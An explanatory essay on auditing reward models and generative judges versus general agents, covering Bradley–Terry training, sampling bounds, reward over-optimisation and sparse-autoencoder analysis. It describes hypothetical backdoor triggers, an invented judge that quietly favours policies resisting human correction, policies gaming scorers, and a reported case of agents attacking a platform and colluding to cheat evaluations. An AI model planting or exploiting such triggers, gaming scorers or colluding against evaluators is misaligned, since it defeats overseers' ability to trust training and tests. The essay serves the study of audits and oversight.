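# Why auditing a narrow scoring model may be more tractable than auditing a general agent

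## Scoring models, general agents and what an audit has to establish

A scoring model is an AI model that reads a piece of text, usually a question with a candidate answer, and returns a score or verdict. Developers use scoring models to grade other models on benchmarks, to moderate content and, most consequentially, to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers, a scoring model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Errors in the scores therefore shape how the policy behaves after training. In *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting such scoring models, Nadaf (2026) calls them "the most safety-critical component of the alignment pipeline".

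Here, an audit is an investigation of whether a model has objectives or dispositions that its developers did not intend. General agents are hard to audit because they act over many steps, with tools and free text, on tasks that nobody fixed in advance. Much of that difficulty seems to disappear when the model only returns scores. How much actually disappears depends on the scoring model's internals, which differ considerably between the two common designs.

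### How engineers make a reward model

Engineers make a reward model out of an ordinary language model. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, refines the list layer by layer, and finally multiplies it by an output matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a value for how likely it is to come next. The length of the list is the model's width. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary holds about 128,000 tokens, so the output matrix has 4,096 × 128,000 entries, roughly 524 million. To get a reward model, engineers remove that matrix and put one of size 4,096 × 1 in its place. The replacement is the value head. It takes the list of numbers at the last token of the answer, written *h* below, and collapses it into a single score:

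$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, *w* is the head's 4,096 weights, and *b* is a constant. Neither training nor inference uses the outputs at any earlier token.

A fresh value head returns meaningless numbers. Their meaning comes from preference pairs. Human annotators, or a carefully prompted language model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then converts two scores into the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$:

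$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the probability is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The correction to the weights would also be larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) derives from the loss that this correction scales with one minus the probability, which is 0.82 for the misordered pair and 0.18 for the correctly ordered one.

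Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing because only their difference enters the formula, so a raw score has no natural zero. Scores also have no common unit across models. On pairs that test helpfulness, Nadaf measured an average gap between the two answers of 6.4 in one open reward model, Skywork, and 0.08 in another, ArmoRM. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of an answer the annotators happened to use on the sampled pairs. That is a looser measure than the word "preference" suggests, and an audit of what a reward model favors has to start from it.

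### How a generative judge differs

A generative judge keeps its vocabulary matrix and writes its verdict as text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) defines it as a function $R = P_\theta(X, C)$, in which a language model with weights *θ* takes a set of samples *X* and a context *C* and produces an evaluation *R*. The evaluation is an absolute rating for one sample, a comparison for two, and a ranking for more than two. The context holds the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples, so the operator can change the judge's task by changing the prompt. For example, a template from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces, instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers, explain its verdict briefly, and finish with A or B for the better answer or C for a tie.

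None of this requires changing the model. A developer can prompt an off-the-shelf assistant, but can also train it further on preference labels. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) does this training both with and without written reasoning before the verdict. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for scorers, would reserve the phrase "generative reward modeling" for judgements that feed back into training and use "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) for the general practice. Some hybrids blur the boundary with reward models by writing a critique before returning a scalar.

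Developers can also restrict an LLM judge's output until it is almost as narrow as a reward model's. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge gets one criterion at a time and emits a single token, True or False, and each True earns a preset reward. But a general text generator still produces that token, and the form of the request can change it. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model returned a 3 on a five-point similarity scale, but "No" when asked a yes-or-no question about whether the descriptions were similar.

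The table sets both designs beside a general agent.

| | Reward model | Generative judge | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A prompt and one response, or a dialogue | Instructions and criteria, plus one or more candidate texts, sometimes images or code | A task, then whatever files, web pages, tools and people send back |
| Outputs | One number | A rating, label or ranking in text, often after written reasoning | Free text and actions |
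| Steps | One pass through the network | One pass per written token, from a single token to a long chain of reasoning | Many rounds of reasoning, action and observation |
| Memory | None from one input to the next | Usually none from one input to the next; its own reasoning within one | A running record of the task, often with notes or files that outlast it |
| Tools | None | Usually none | Search, code execution, other software |
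| Who chooses the inputs | The operator picks the prompts; the policy writes the responses | The same, and the operator writes the instructions | Users, the environment and the agent's own earlier actions |

An auditor has to store more for a general agent than for a scoring model. For a self-improving agent, *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes an evidence bundle for every new skill it adopts, containing tool arguments, tool outputs, interface checks, test results, and the identity and version of each verifier. For a reward model, the complete record of a decision is the input text, the weights and the score it outputs.

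Two entries in the table need qualification. Al Masoud and colleagues note a drift toward "Agent-as-a-Judge" systems, and for an auditor's purposes, a judge that uses tools and works over several rounds belongs in the right-hand column. A reward model's inputs also change as the policy it scores is trained. The operator controls the prompts, but the policy writes the responses, and training steadily pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, including responses that exploit the scorer's weak points.

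### Bias, backdoor and hidden goal

A scoring model has a bias when its score depends systematically on a property that the developers did not mean to reward or punish. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten open reward models and found that they systematically devalued references to identity groups, among them "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". The researchers suspect that this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. Reward models pick up biases easily because a preference label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that in Bradley–Terry training the model has to infer the deciding quality from patterns across many pairs, and that surface correlations are the easiest patterns to learn.

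A backdoor makes a model score abnormally when a particular trigger is present. For example, a contractor who supplies preference labels could slip in several hundred pairs in which the winning answer always contains the phrase "as the lighthouse shows". The trained reward model might then score ordinary text correctly but add three points whenever the phrase appears. Its benchmark accuracy would not change, because no benchmark item contains the phrase.

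A hidden goal is a stable tendency to bring about an outcome that the developers did not intend and that ordinary testing does not show. In another invented case, a judge grades fairly on most subjects but gives slightly higher marks to answers that would make the policy less likely to accept human correction, and does so only on text that resembles training data rather than a test. Those marks are linked by the policy they would produce, rather than by any phrase or topic. A scoring model can pursue such an outcome only through the scores it returns and the policies that people train on them. A reward model has no memory, so it would also have to work out the favourable score afresh from every input.

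The line between a bias and a hidden goal is not sharp, because a bias can also lead to outcomes nobody intended. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers will produce a long-winded policy. The useful test is whether the scores keep favoring the same outcome when circumstances change. If long answers stopped serving the supposed goal, a model with that goal would start favoring short ones, while a model with only a length bias would still favor long ones.

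### Presence and absence

An auditor can show that a scoring model has a fault with one reproducible case, such as two answers that differ only in the trigger phrase but get different scores. Ruling out that fault requires a claim about every input the model might receive, including those nobody thought to try.

Exhaustive search is feasible only for very short replies. Christian, Kirk and colleagues used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. The search covered every possible one-token reply, so it could not miss an unusual score among them. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion two-token replies and around 10^46 nine-token ones, and real responses run to hundreds of tokens.

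Sampling does better, within limits. If an auditor tests 10,000 randomly drawn inputs and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same population would fail. A training run that scores a million responses could still contain about 300 failures, and the bound no longer holds once the population shifts, as it does when the policy learns. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a planted trigger. The lighthouse phrase might have almost no chance of appearing in any sample the auditor would draw, but an attacker can still use it deliberately.

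An audit that aims to show that a fault is absent also needs evidence from inside the model. If the auditor can explain nearly all of the computation that produces the scores, little remains that could contain an unintended objective. Coverage is the share of a model's inputs, or of its internal computation, that an audit has examined and explained. The audit distribution is the population of inputs from which the auditor draws test cases. A defensible negative finding has to state both, and show that the unexplained computation is too small or too isolated to produce the fault.

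### Tools for looking inside

Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the final *h* is the sum of the initial encoding and 64 of these outputs. An auditor can read activations or overwrite them. Activation patching copies one component's activations from the run on a good answer into the run on a bad one, or the reverse, and measures how the score changes. Only overwriting gives evidence of what causes the score, and Nadaf found that reading and overwriting can point to quite different components.

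A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable property of the input. A single coordinate rarely means anything by itself, because a network can represent many more features than it has coordinates, as long as few are active at once. For example, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, found one feature that responds to calculation and programming and another that responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respectful communication.

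A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find such directions. Its encoder converts an activation vector *h* into a long list of feature strengths $z_i$ and, in a common variant, sets all but the *K* largest to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector from what is left:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i + b$$

where each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature and *b* is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues used a dictionary 16 times the model's width and kept 3/64 of the width active, which for a width of 4,096 comes to 65,536 features with at most 192 in use for any one input. The reconstruction is never exact. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild is a part of the model that this method has not examined.

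A probe is a small classifier, often with just one weight per coordinate, trained to detect a chosen property from a model's activations, such as whether an answer flatters the user. In a reward model, the natural place to apply one is the vector at the last token, which *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) treats as a "preference representation" because the value head maps it directly to the score. A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about the property, but not that the score depends on that information. A probe also can't find a property that nobody thought to look for.

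A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers treat the network as a graph, with attention heads (the units of an attention block) and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They then search for a sparse part of the graph that can produce the behaviour on its own. Feldhus and colleagues test a candidate by running the model on a corrupted input, restoring only the circuit's edges to their original values, and measuring how much of the original rating comes back. The result holds for the behaviour and inputs they traced, but it doesn't show what the same components do elsewhere.

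### The argument and the main objection to it

With these terms in place, the case for auditing the narrow model can go into numbered steps.

1. The inputs of a scoring model come from a known distribution, which the auditor can sample.
2. Its output is a single number, so any misbehaviour must appear as a score that is too high or too low.
3. Its task is bounded. It judges a text and stops, with no tools, no plan to carry out and no memory to carry one in.
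4. Hence an unintended objective has fewer places to hide than it would in a general agent.
5. Hence an audit of given effort can examine and explain a larger share of what the model does, and a clean result counts for more.

Several researchers have stated parts of this argument, but it is fairer to treat the whole chain as an assembly of such parts than as one author's thesis. Nadaf argues that reward models are in several structural respects easier to interpret than text-writing models, because the quantity to explain is one number rather than a distribution over some 50,000 tokens, preference data come as ready-made contrasting pairs, and the value head's weights fix in advance the direction along which to measure. This is a version of step 2, though it concerns interpretability in general rather than hidden goals. Christian and colleagues argue that the scalar output makes exhaustive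 search possible, which supports step 2 and, for one-token answers, step 1. Steps 4 and 5 require a further inference from these conveniences.

The main objection is that most scoring models are built on general assistants. Replacing the output matrix of Llama 3.1 8B with a value head removes about 524 million parameters and leaves about 7.5 billion, which Meta trained on a wide range of text for purposes unrelated to scoring. Preference training adjusts the remaining parameters but does not erase everything the model learned earlier. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the values of the underlying language model influence the scores.

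The objection relies on a distinction that the numbered steps blur. A model has a narrow interface if its inputs, outputs and task are restricted, whatever it contains. It performs a narrow computation if it contains little beyond what its task needs. A model can have a narrow interface without performing a narrow computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that reward models range from 350 million parameters to versions of Llama with 70 billion, and all return a single scalar from a single pass. Steps 1 to 3 describe the interface, but steps 4 and 5 are largely about the computation, so they follow only with a further premise connecting the two. One possible premise is that only a small part of the network is used when the model scores inputs, so the auditor could ignore the rest. Another is that engineers can remove the rest. Both are empirical claims that could be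 false for a given model.

A defender of the view that scoring models are easier to audit can also argue that the interface limits what they can do. A reward model that only outputs scores cannot send an email or copy its own weights, and any goal it pursues through those scores leaves evidence in them. This restriction is real, but it is weaker than it sounds when a training run uses millions of the model's outputs. It also holds only while the model is confined to scoring. Many generative judges are the same model that elsewhere answers questions and runs tools, and only a prompt makes it a judge.

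## The input side: how far a fixed distribution can be covered

Step 1 of the argument is that a scoring model's inputs come from a known distribution. Before a reward model is used to train a policy, the operator has the list of prompts and the current policy can generate answers to them, so an auditor can sample as many prompt–answer pairs as the budget allows from the same source the training run will use. If the sampling is random and the source doesn't change, the rate of bad scores in the sample estimates the rate in use. Nobody can sample the web pages, files and messages that a general agent will encounter next month in this way.

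The estimated failure rate also depends on how the auditor identifies a bad score. Reward scores have no natural zero, so a single score can rarely be called wrong on its own, and the usual check is whether the model puts two answers in the right order. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define a reward model's error along these lines, as how often it disagrees with the true reward about the order of two typical answers. Every real reward model misorders some pairs, so an auditor looking for a backdoor or a hidden goal needs a narrower definition of failure, such as a score that jumps by several points because of something irrelevant to the answer's quality.

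### Scoring every one-token answer

The exhaustive one-token search by Christian and colleagues covered ten models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the leaderboard's best 2-billion-parameter model. All ten were built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Their vocabularies include emoji, code fragments and runs of whitespace as well as words, so the search also scored replies that no person would think to test.

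Two models from the same developer scored answers to the question about the greatest thing ever very differently. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, with a score of 4.56, and also ranked "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" high (the last is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The one built on Llama favoured "freedom" and "opportunity". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. The Llama-based model's two lowest tokens were ".assertFalse", at −11.4, and "homosexuals", at −11.3. The researchers read the Gemma-based model's pattern as a trace of training for harmlessness and the Llama-based model's as a trace of training for helpfulness, but they could only infer this because developers document their training data poorly.

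A low score for a word in reply to an odd question might mean little, so the researchers compared the models' rankings with human ones from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two Wikipedia subjects they rank higher. It had 12,515 users and 1.8 million comparisons covering about 7,500 items. People placed "Black people" around 203rd, while the models' average rank for it was 6,591st. Overall agreement was moderate. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between pairs of models. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the volunteers were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not, but these differences don't easily explain a drop of more than 6,000 places. The researchers attribute the drop to identity terms appearing disproportionately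 in the unsafe or rejected answers of the training data.

The complete rankings also revealed patterns that a checklist of known biases might have left out. More common words scored higher in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, largely because positive words are common. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in two of the ten models for "best", but in eight for "worst". Models built on the same base also tended to rank tokens similarly, an early sign of the differences between base models that a later exhaustive search found.

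This method is attractive for an audit because it needs no hypothesis. The auditor sorts the whole list and reads both ends. But the list is complete only for replies, not for prompts. The researchers scored full vocabularies against three closely related questions, so they would have missed a fault that depends on some other prompt.

### Beyond one token

Suppose an auditor's hardware can score 1,000 replies a second. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, scoring every one-token reply to a single prompt would take about two minutes. Scoring all 16 billion two-token replies would take 190 days, and scoring all the three-token replies would take about 66,000 years.

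Christian and colleagues therefore switched to a guided search for longer replies, using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an existing algorithm for finding text that makes assistants break their rules. It starts from a filler string and repeatedly uses the model's gradients to propose token swaps. In the smallest Gemma-based model, the best one-token reply to the "greatest thing" question had scored 4.56 and the worst −9.6. Searches over two- and three-token replies found scores as high as 9.4, for "LIFE" preceded by two asterisks and followed by a full stop, and as low as −12.6. The one-token search was exhaustive, but its highest and lowest scores did not bound those of replies two tokens longer.

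Some of the high-scoring replies were close to nonsense. For a prompt asking for the worst thing ever, the same model gave 7.5 to a string that began with "PHD HERE" and ended with "This famous response WINS!" Content-free text has also raised the scores given by some generative judges. Guided search is good at finding such cases, but it follows local improvements from a chosen starting point, so when it finds nothing, the auditor learns little about the replies the search didn't test.

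### What a clean sample rules out

The limit of about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean tests is one case of a general rule. If a fraction *p* of inputs would fail, then *n* independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After a million tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be 3 in a million, and reducing that figure tenfold requires ten times as many tests.

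If a trigger occurs in one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a one in a thousand chance of including it, so the audit will almost certainly pass a model that has the fault. A 95% chance of including the trigger at least once requires about 3 billion tests. At 1,000 tests a second, that would take five weeks of computing, which is not unreasonable, but the auditors would also need a way to detect one strange score among 3 billion. A planted phrase of six or seven words would usually be even rarer than one in a billion.

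A fault that rare hardly matters if the trigger only turns up by accident. A training run that scores ten million answers would have about a 1% chance of encountering it, and one wrong score in ten million has no visible effect on the policy. But the trigger's natural frequency is irrelevant if an attacker uses the phrase deliberately. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs. The policy itself could also make the trigger more common. If it produces the phrase once by chance and receives a high score, training makes the phrase slightly more likely.

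### When the policy moves the inputs

That last possibility undermines the word "fixed". The 3/*n* limit applies to answers from the policy that the auditor sampled, written $\pi_0$ here. Training produces a new policy $\pi$, and the question is how much worse the failure rate can get. Suppose that $\pi$ gives no answer more than *M* times as often as $\pi_0$ did. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers in the set of failures *F* gives

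$$\pi(F) = \sum_{y \in F} \pi(y) \;\le\; M \sum_{y \in F} \pi_0(y) = M\,\pi_0(F)$$

The new failure rate is at most *M* times the old one. The auditor does not need to know what the failures look like.

For best-of-*N* sampling, *M* = *N*. The method draws *N* answers from $\pi_0$ and returns the one with the highest score. It can only return an answer it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given answer in *N* tries is at most *N* times the chance in a single draw. Sriraman and Block use this fact to prove that a reward model's ordering error under best-of-*N* is at most *N* times its error on the original answers. After a million clean tests, best-of-64 sampling has a failure rate of at most 64 × 3 in a million, or about 2 in 10,000.

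How close the true rate comes to that limit depends on whether the failure makes a score too high or too low. When the score is hugely inflated, best-of-64 picks nearly every such answer it draws, and the rate rises almost 64-fold. Selection discards answers whose scores are far too low, so if a model marked down every mention of some group, an auditor who inspected only the winning answers would see none of those failures.

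Reinforcement learning offers no such small *M*. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from $\pi_0$. Under the standard penalty, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{\beta \hat r(y)}$, up to a constant, where $\hat r$ is the learned score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the old policy gave two answers equally often, and their scores are 5 points apart. At β = 2 the new policy gives the better-scoring one $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for policies of this exponential form the largest ratio can be exponentially large while the average ratio stays small. Long answers can also make the ratio large. A policy that makes each token of a 500-token answer just 5% more likely makes the whole answer 39 billion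 times more likely. Once *M* passes about 333,000, a million clean tests no longer give a useful limit, because the limit exceeds 100%.

### Over-optimisation in practice

In research on reward over-optimisation, a policy's score keeps rising after its real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. This is evidence of actual failure, which a vacuous bound alone does not provide.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. To have a true reward they could measure, they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead of human annotators to label the preference data. They trained proxy reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. They measured each policy's drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's answers, in units called nats. The gold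 score first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and then declined. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the size of the policy made little difference, though *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they tested only two policy sizes.

The newest measurements relate the safe amount of drift to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts they generated 8,192 answers, let each proxy pick the best of *N* for values of *N* up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score that any *N* achieved. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

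$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln C,\; K\}}$$

where *C* is the number of comparisons and *K* the divergence in nats. The prediction for *C* fitted well: for the smallest proxy it explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57% for a straight line. (A plain logarithm fitted that proxy about equally well. With noiseless labels, the two larger ones favoured the square root.)

Collecting more data is an inefficient way to get a stable input distribution. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but the predicted gain by only about 1.4. To double the divergence that a reward model can support, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, leaving aside a constant for how well they carry over between prompts. Aouad and colleagues worked with a model's preferences and a fixed pool of answers, and they name human preferences and actual policy training as the next things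 to test.

The decline also appears when answers are checked against known solutions rather than another model's judgment. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-*N* selection with an open reward model first improved accuracy and then reduced it as *N* grew, even as the selected answers' scores kept rising. They attribute the decline to answers that the original model rarely gives, on which the reward model makes more errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes, and adds that more reasoning capacity in a judge does not necessarily make it more robust. Good results on a fixed test set are limited evidence that a scorer will train a good policy, because accuracy on the test set and the quality of the resulting policy are different things, as *Scaling Laws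 for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats as already established.

These experiments measure ordinary scoring errors and involve no hidden goals. They matter to an audit because training rewards a policy for exploiting a fault that inflates scores, whatever the fault's origin. A policy under optimization pressure therefore tends to move out of the region the auditor tested and toward the faults. Capable agents may also study a scorer deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and their main aim was apparently to understand an evaluation's scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

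### Auditing again, limiting drift, spotting the unfamiliar

A defender of step 1 can answer that the distribution need only be known at each moment, since the auditor can draw a fresh sample from the current policy at intervals and test again. This works, but it takes more testing and gives weaker limits. Twenty audits of a million tests each require 20 million tests. For all twenty limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to hold with 99.75% confidence, which raises each limit from 3 in a million to 6 in a million. Each result also describes the policy at one checkpoint, and it applies to the next stretch of training only to the extent that the policy changes slowly. Developers can also retrain the reward model on the new answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that Gao and his co-authors found this slows over-optimisation, though each round of retraining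 helps less. But a retrained reward model is a new model, and the evidence gathered on its predecessor does not automatically carry over.

Another answer is to limit how far the policy can move. Most developers already do this with a budget or penalty on KL divergence, but KL is an average, so it can stay low while a few rare answers become enormously more common. For each of three measures of distance, the table shows how high the failure rate could get, after a million clean tests, if the policy moved as far as best-of-64 sampling moves it.

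| What the developer limits | Value for best-of-64 | Worst possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of new to old probability | 64 | 0.02% |
| Average of that ratio over the new policy's answers | 32 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 3.2 nats | 30% |

The worst case for KL is a policy that puts nearly all its drift into the failures. Training won't necessarily produce such a policy, but a scorer that overrates exactly those failures pushes training towards it. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) likewise reports an argument that KL regularisation can be too weak to prevent reward hacking reliably.

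Some methods set stricter limits. Huang and colleagues penalise the χ² divergence, which depends on the average ratio in the table's second row, and prove that their method's performance never falls below a certain level, however many answers it samples. Sriraman and Block use a simple rule to cap the largest ratio at *M*. The rule draws *N* answers and returns a random one from the top *N*/*M*. With 6,400 draws and *M* = 64, it picks at random from the best 100, and drawing more answers never pushes the ratio above 64.

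The two papers reach different conclusions about plain best-of-*N* because they use different measures. Huang and colleagues prove it suboptimal for expected true reward, while Sriraman and Block prove that, when properly tuned, it is close to optimal for the win rate, the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins. As Sriraman and Block explain, the unfavourable examples for best-of-*N* rely on a small set of improbable answers that greatly affect expected reward but barely change the win rate. An auditor has reason to prefer expected reward as the measure, because someone checking for backdoors is looking for rare answers with large consequences. Both methods also select from a fixed model's answers at the time of a request, so they do not supply a small *M* for a policy whose weights reinforcement learning has changed.

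Developers can also combine several reward models, or lower the score where the model is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues list both as ways to mitigate over-optimisation. An ensemble helps when its models make different errors. If they all learned from similar data to devalue the same group, averaging their scores won't correct the fault.

Finally, the operator can watch for unfamiliar inputs. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so for each answer in training the operator can compute how likely it was under the audited policy and how likely it is now, and set aside those whose ratio exceeds some cap *M*. The earlier inequality still applies to the rest, which gives

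$$\pi(F) \;\le\; M\,\pi_0(F) + \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} > M\right]$$

The operator can estimate the last term directly as the share of answers the monitor flags. With a cap of 1,000 and a million tests without a failure, unflagged failures make up at most 0.3% of all answers. If the policy has learned to insert a once-in-a-billion phrase, answers containing it will have very large ratios unless other changes happen to offset them. The monitor's weakness is false alarms. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the geometric mean of the ratio is already about 22,000, so a cap of 1,000 would probably flag most of the policy's answers, and someone would have to examine every flagged answer or give up the guarantee.

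Still, an auditor of a general agent cannot make this check on most of what the agent reads, because nobody can compute how probable a web page or a stranger's email was last month. The operator of a judge that moderates public posts cannot make it either, however narrow the judge's output. The check works only for scoring models whose inputs come from another model that the operator controls, and it covers only that model's answers. If the prompts change, or an outsider can write them, the auditor has to sample again.

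## The output side: explaining a single number

Step 2 of the argument holds that any fault in a reward model has to show up in its scores. If so, the auditor has one quantity to explain, and the value head turns part of that explanation into simple arithmetic. The arithmetic leaves the rest of the score unexplained, which is a problem because recent experiments suggest that a few per cent of a score can be enough to pass a trait to a policy.

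### Splitting a score difference into parts

The value head multiplies the last internal vector *h* by fixed weights *w* and adds a constant. Suppose an auditor trains an SAE on that vector and keeps track of the error *e*, the part of *h* that the SAE fails to rebuild. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the constants cancel, and the difference between the scores is

$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i (z_i^A - z_i^B)\, w^\top d_i \;+\; w^\top (e^A - e^B)$$

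Each term in the sum is the contribution of one feature. It multiplies how much more active the feature is on A than on B by the weight that the value head gives to the feature's direction. The last term is the unexplained remainder. (Llama models rescale *h* just before the head, so there the auditor has to train the SAE on the rescaled vector.)

Suppose A scores 2.0 points more than B. A feature for worked calculations contributes +1.5, a feature for polite phrasing +0.9, and a feature for unsupported claims −0.8. Together they explain 1.6 points, leaving a remainder of 0.4. A would win without the remainder, so the auditor's account of why it won is basically right. Now suppose the features in a closer pair add up to −0.3, with the same remainder of 0.4. A wins by 0.1, but an auditor who looked only at the features would have predicted a win for B. A hidden goal that shifts scores by a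 few tenths of a point would change the winner mostly in close pairs like this one.

The auditor can at least measure the remainder exactly, since it is one number per pair, and can sort a million pairs by its size. If a backdoor adds three points whenever the phrase "as the lighthouse shows" appears, and no feature represents the phrase, the three points become part of the remainder and the pair goes to the top of the list. A small, consistent change to the scores would not stand out. The usual measure of an SAE's quality doesn't help much either, because it averages the reconstruction error over all the coordinates of *h*, while only the error along *w* affects the score. An SAE could therefore reconstruct 95% of the vector's variance and still miss most of the difference between two scores.

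The formula is also exact only at the last vector. An auditor can use it to see that polite phrasing contributed 0.9 points, but not how earlier layers detected that the phrasing was polite. If the SAE is in an earlier layer, its features no longer relate linearly to the score, so the auditor has to remove a feature, rerun the rest of the model and measure the change in score.

The same arithmetic works in an ordinary language model, where the gap between the values for "Yes" and "No" as the next token splits into features, with the difference between two columns of the output matrix in place of *w*. But the auditor of a general agent has no obvious gap to explain. Suppose an agent has deleted a log file. The auditor could explain the first token of the delete command, the choice of that command over a dozen others with the same effect, or a sentence in the agent's reasoning forty steps earlier,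 where the plan first appeared. Each choice leads to a different explanation, and the auditor may pick one that has little to do with why the agent deleted the file. The auditor of a reward model doesn't have to choose, because the score is the quantity that training uses.

### Features in an early preference model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this kind of analysis on a reward model built from GPT-J, an open language model from 2021. They trained SAEs on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features each, and looked for the features that changed the reward most. Removing 32,000 features one at a time would have taken a lot of compute, so they used attribution patching, which estimates from the model's gradients how much the reward would change if each feature were absent. They then removed the 300 features with the largest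 estimates one by one to check the real effect, which took about a hundredth of the compute needed to test them all.

Several of these features had large effects, and few of them reflect well on the model. One responds to "I don't know" and lowers the reward. In one pair of answers, removing it raised the preferred answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's reward unchanged, because the feature was not active there. On a test prompt where "I don't know" was the intended reply, that reply scored below both a joke and the sentence "Paris is the capital of France." Other features penalise parts of web addresses, such as the characters after "https". A group of four features rewards thanks. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, and adding text that conceded the user was right raised it more.

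A reader of the post then counted strings in the training data. Web addresses appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The penalty on addresses is therefore consistent with the labels overall, but in 199 pairs it pushes the model towards the wrong answer unless other features offset it.

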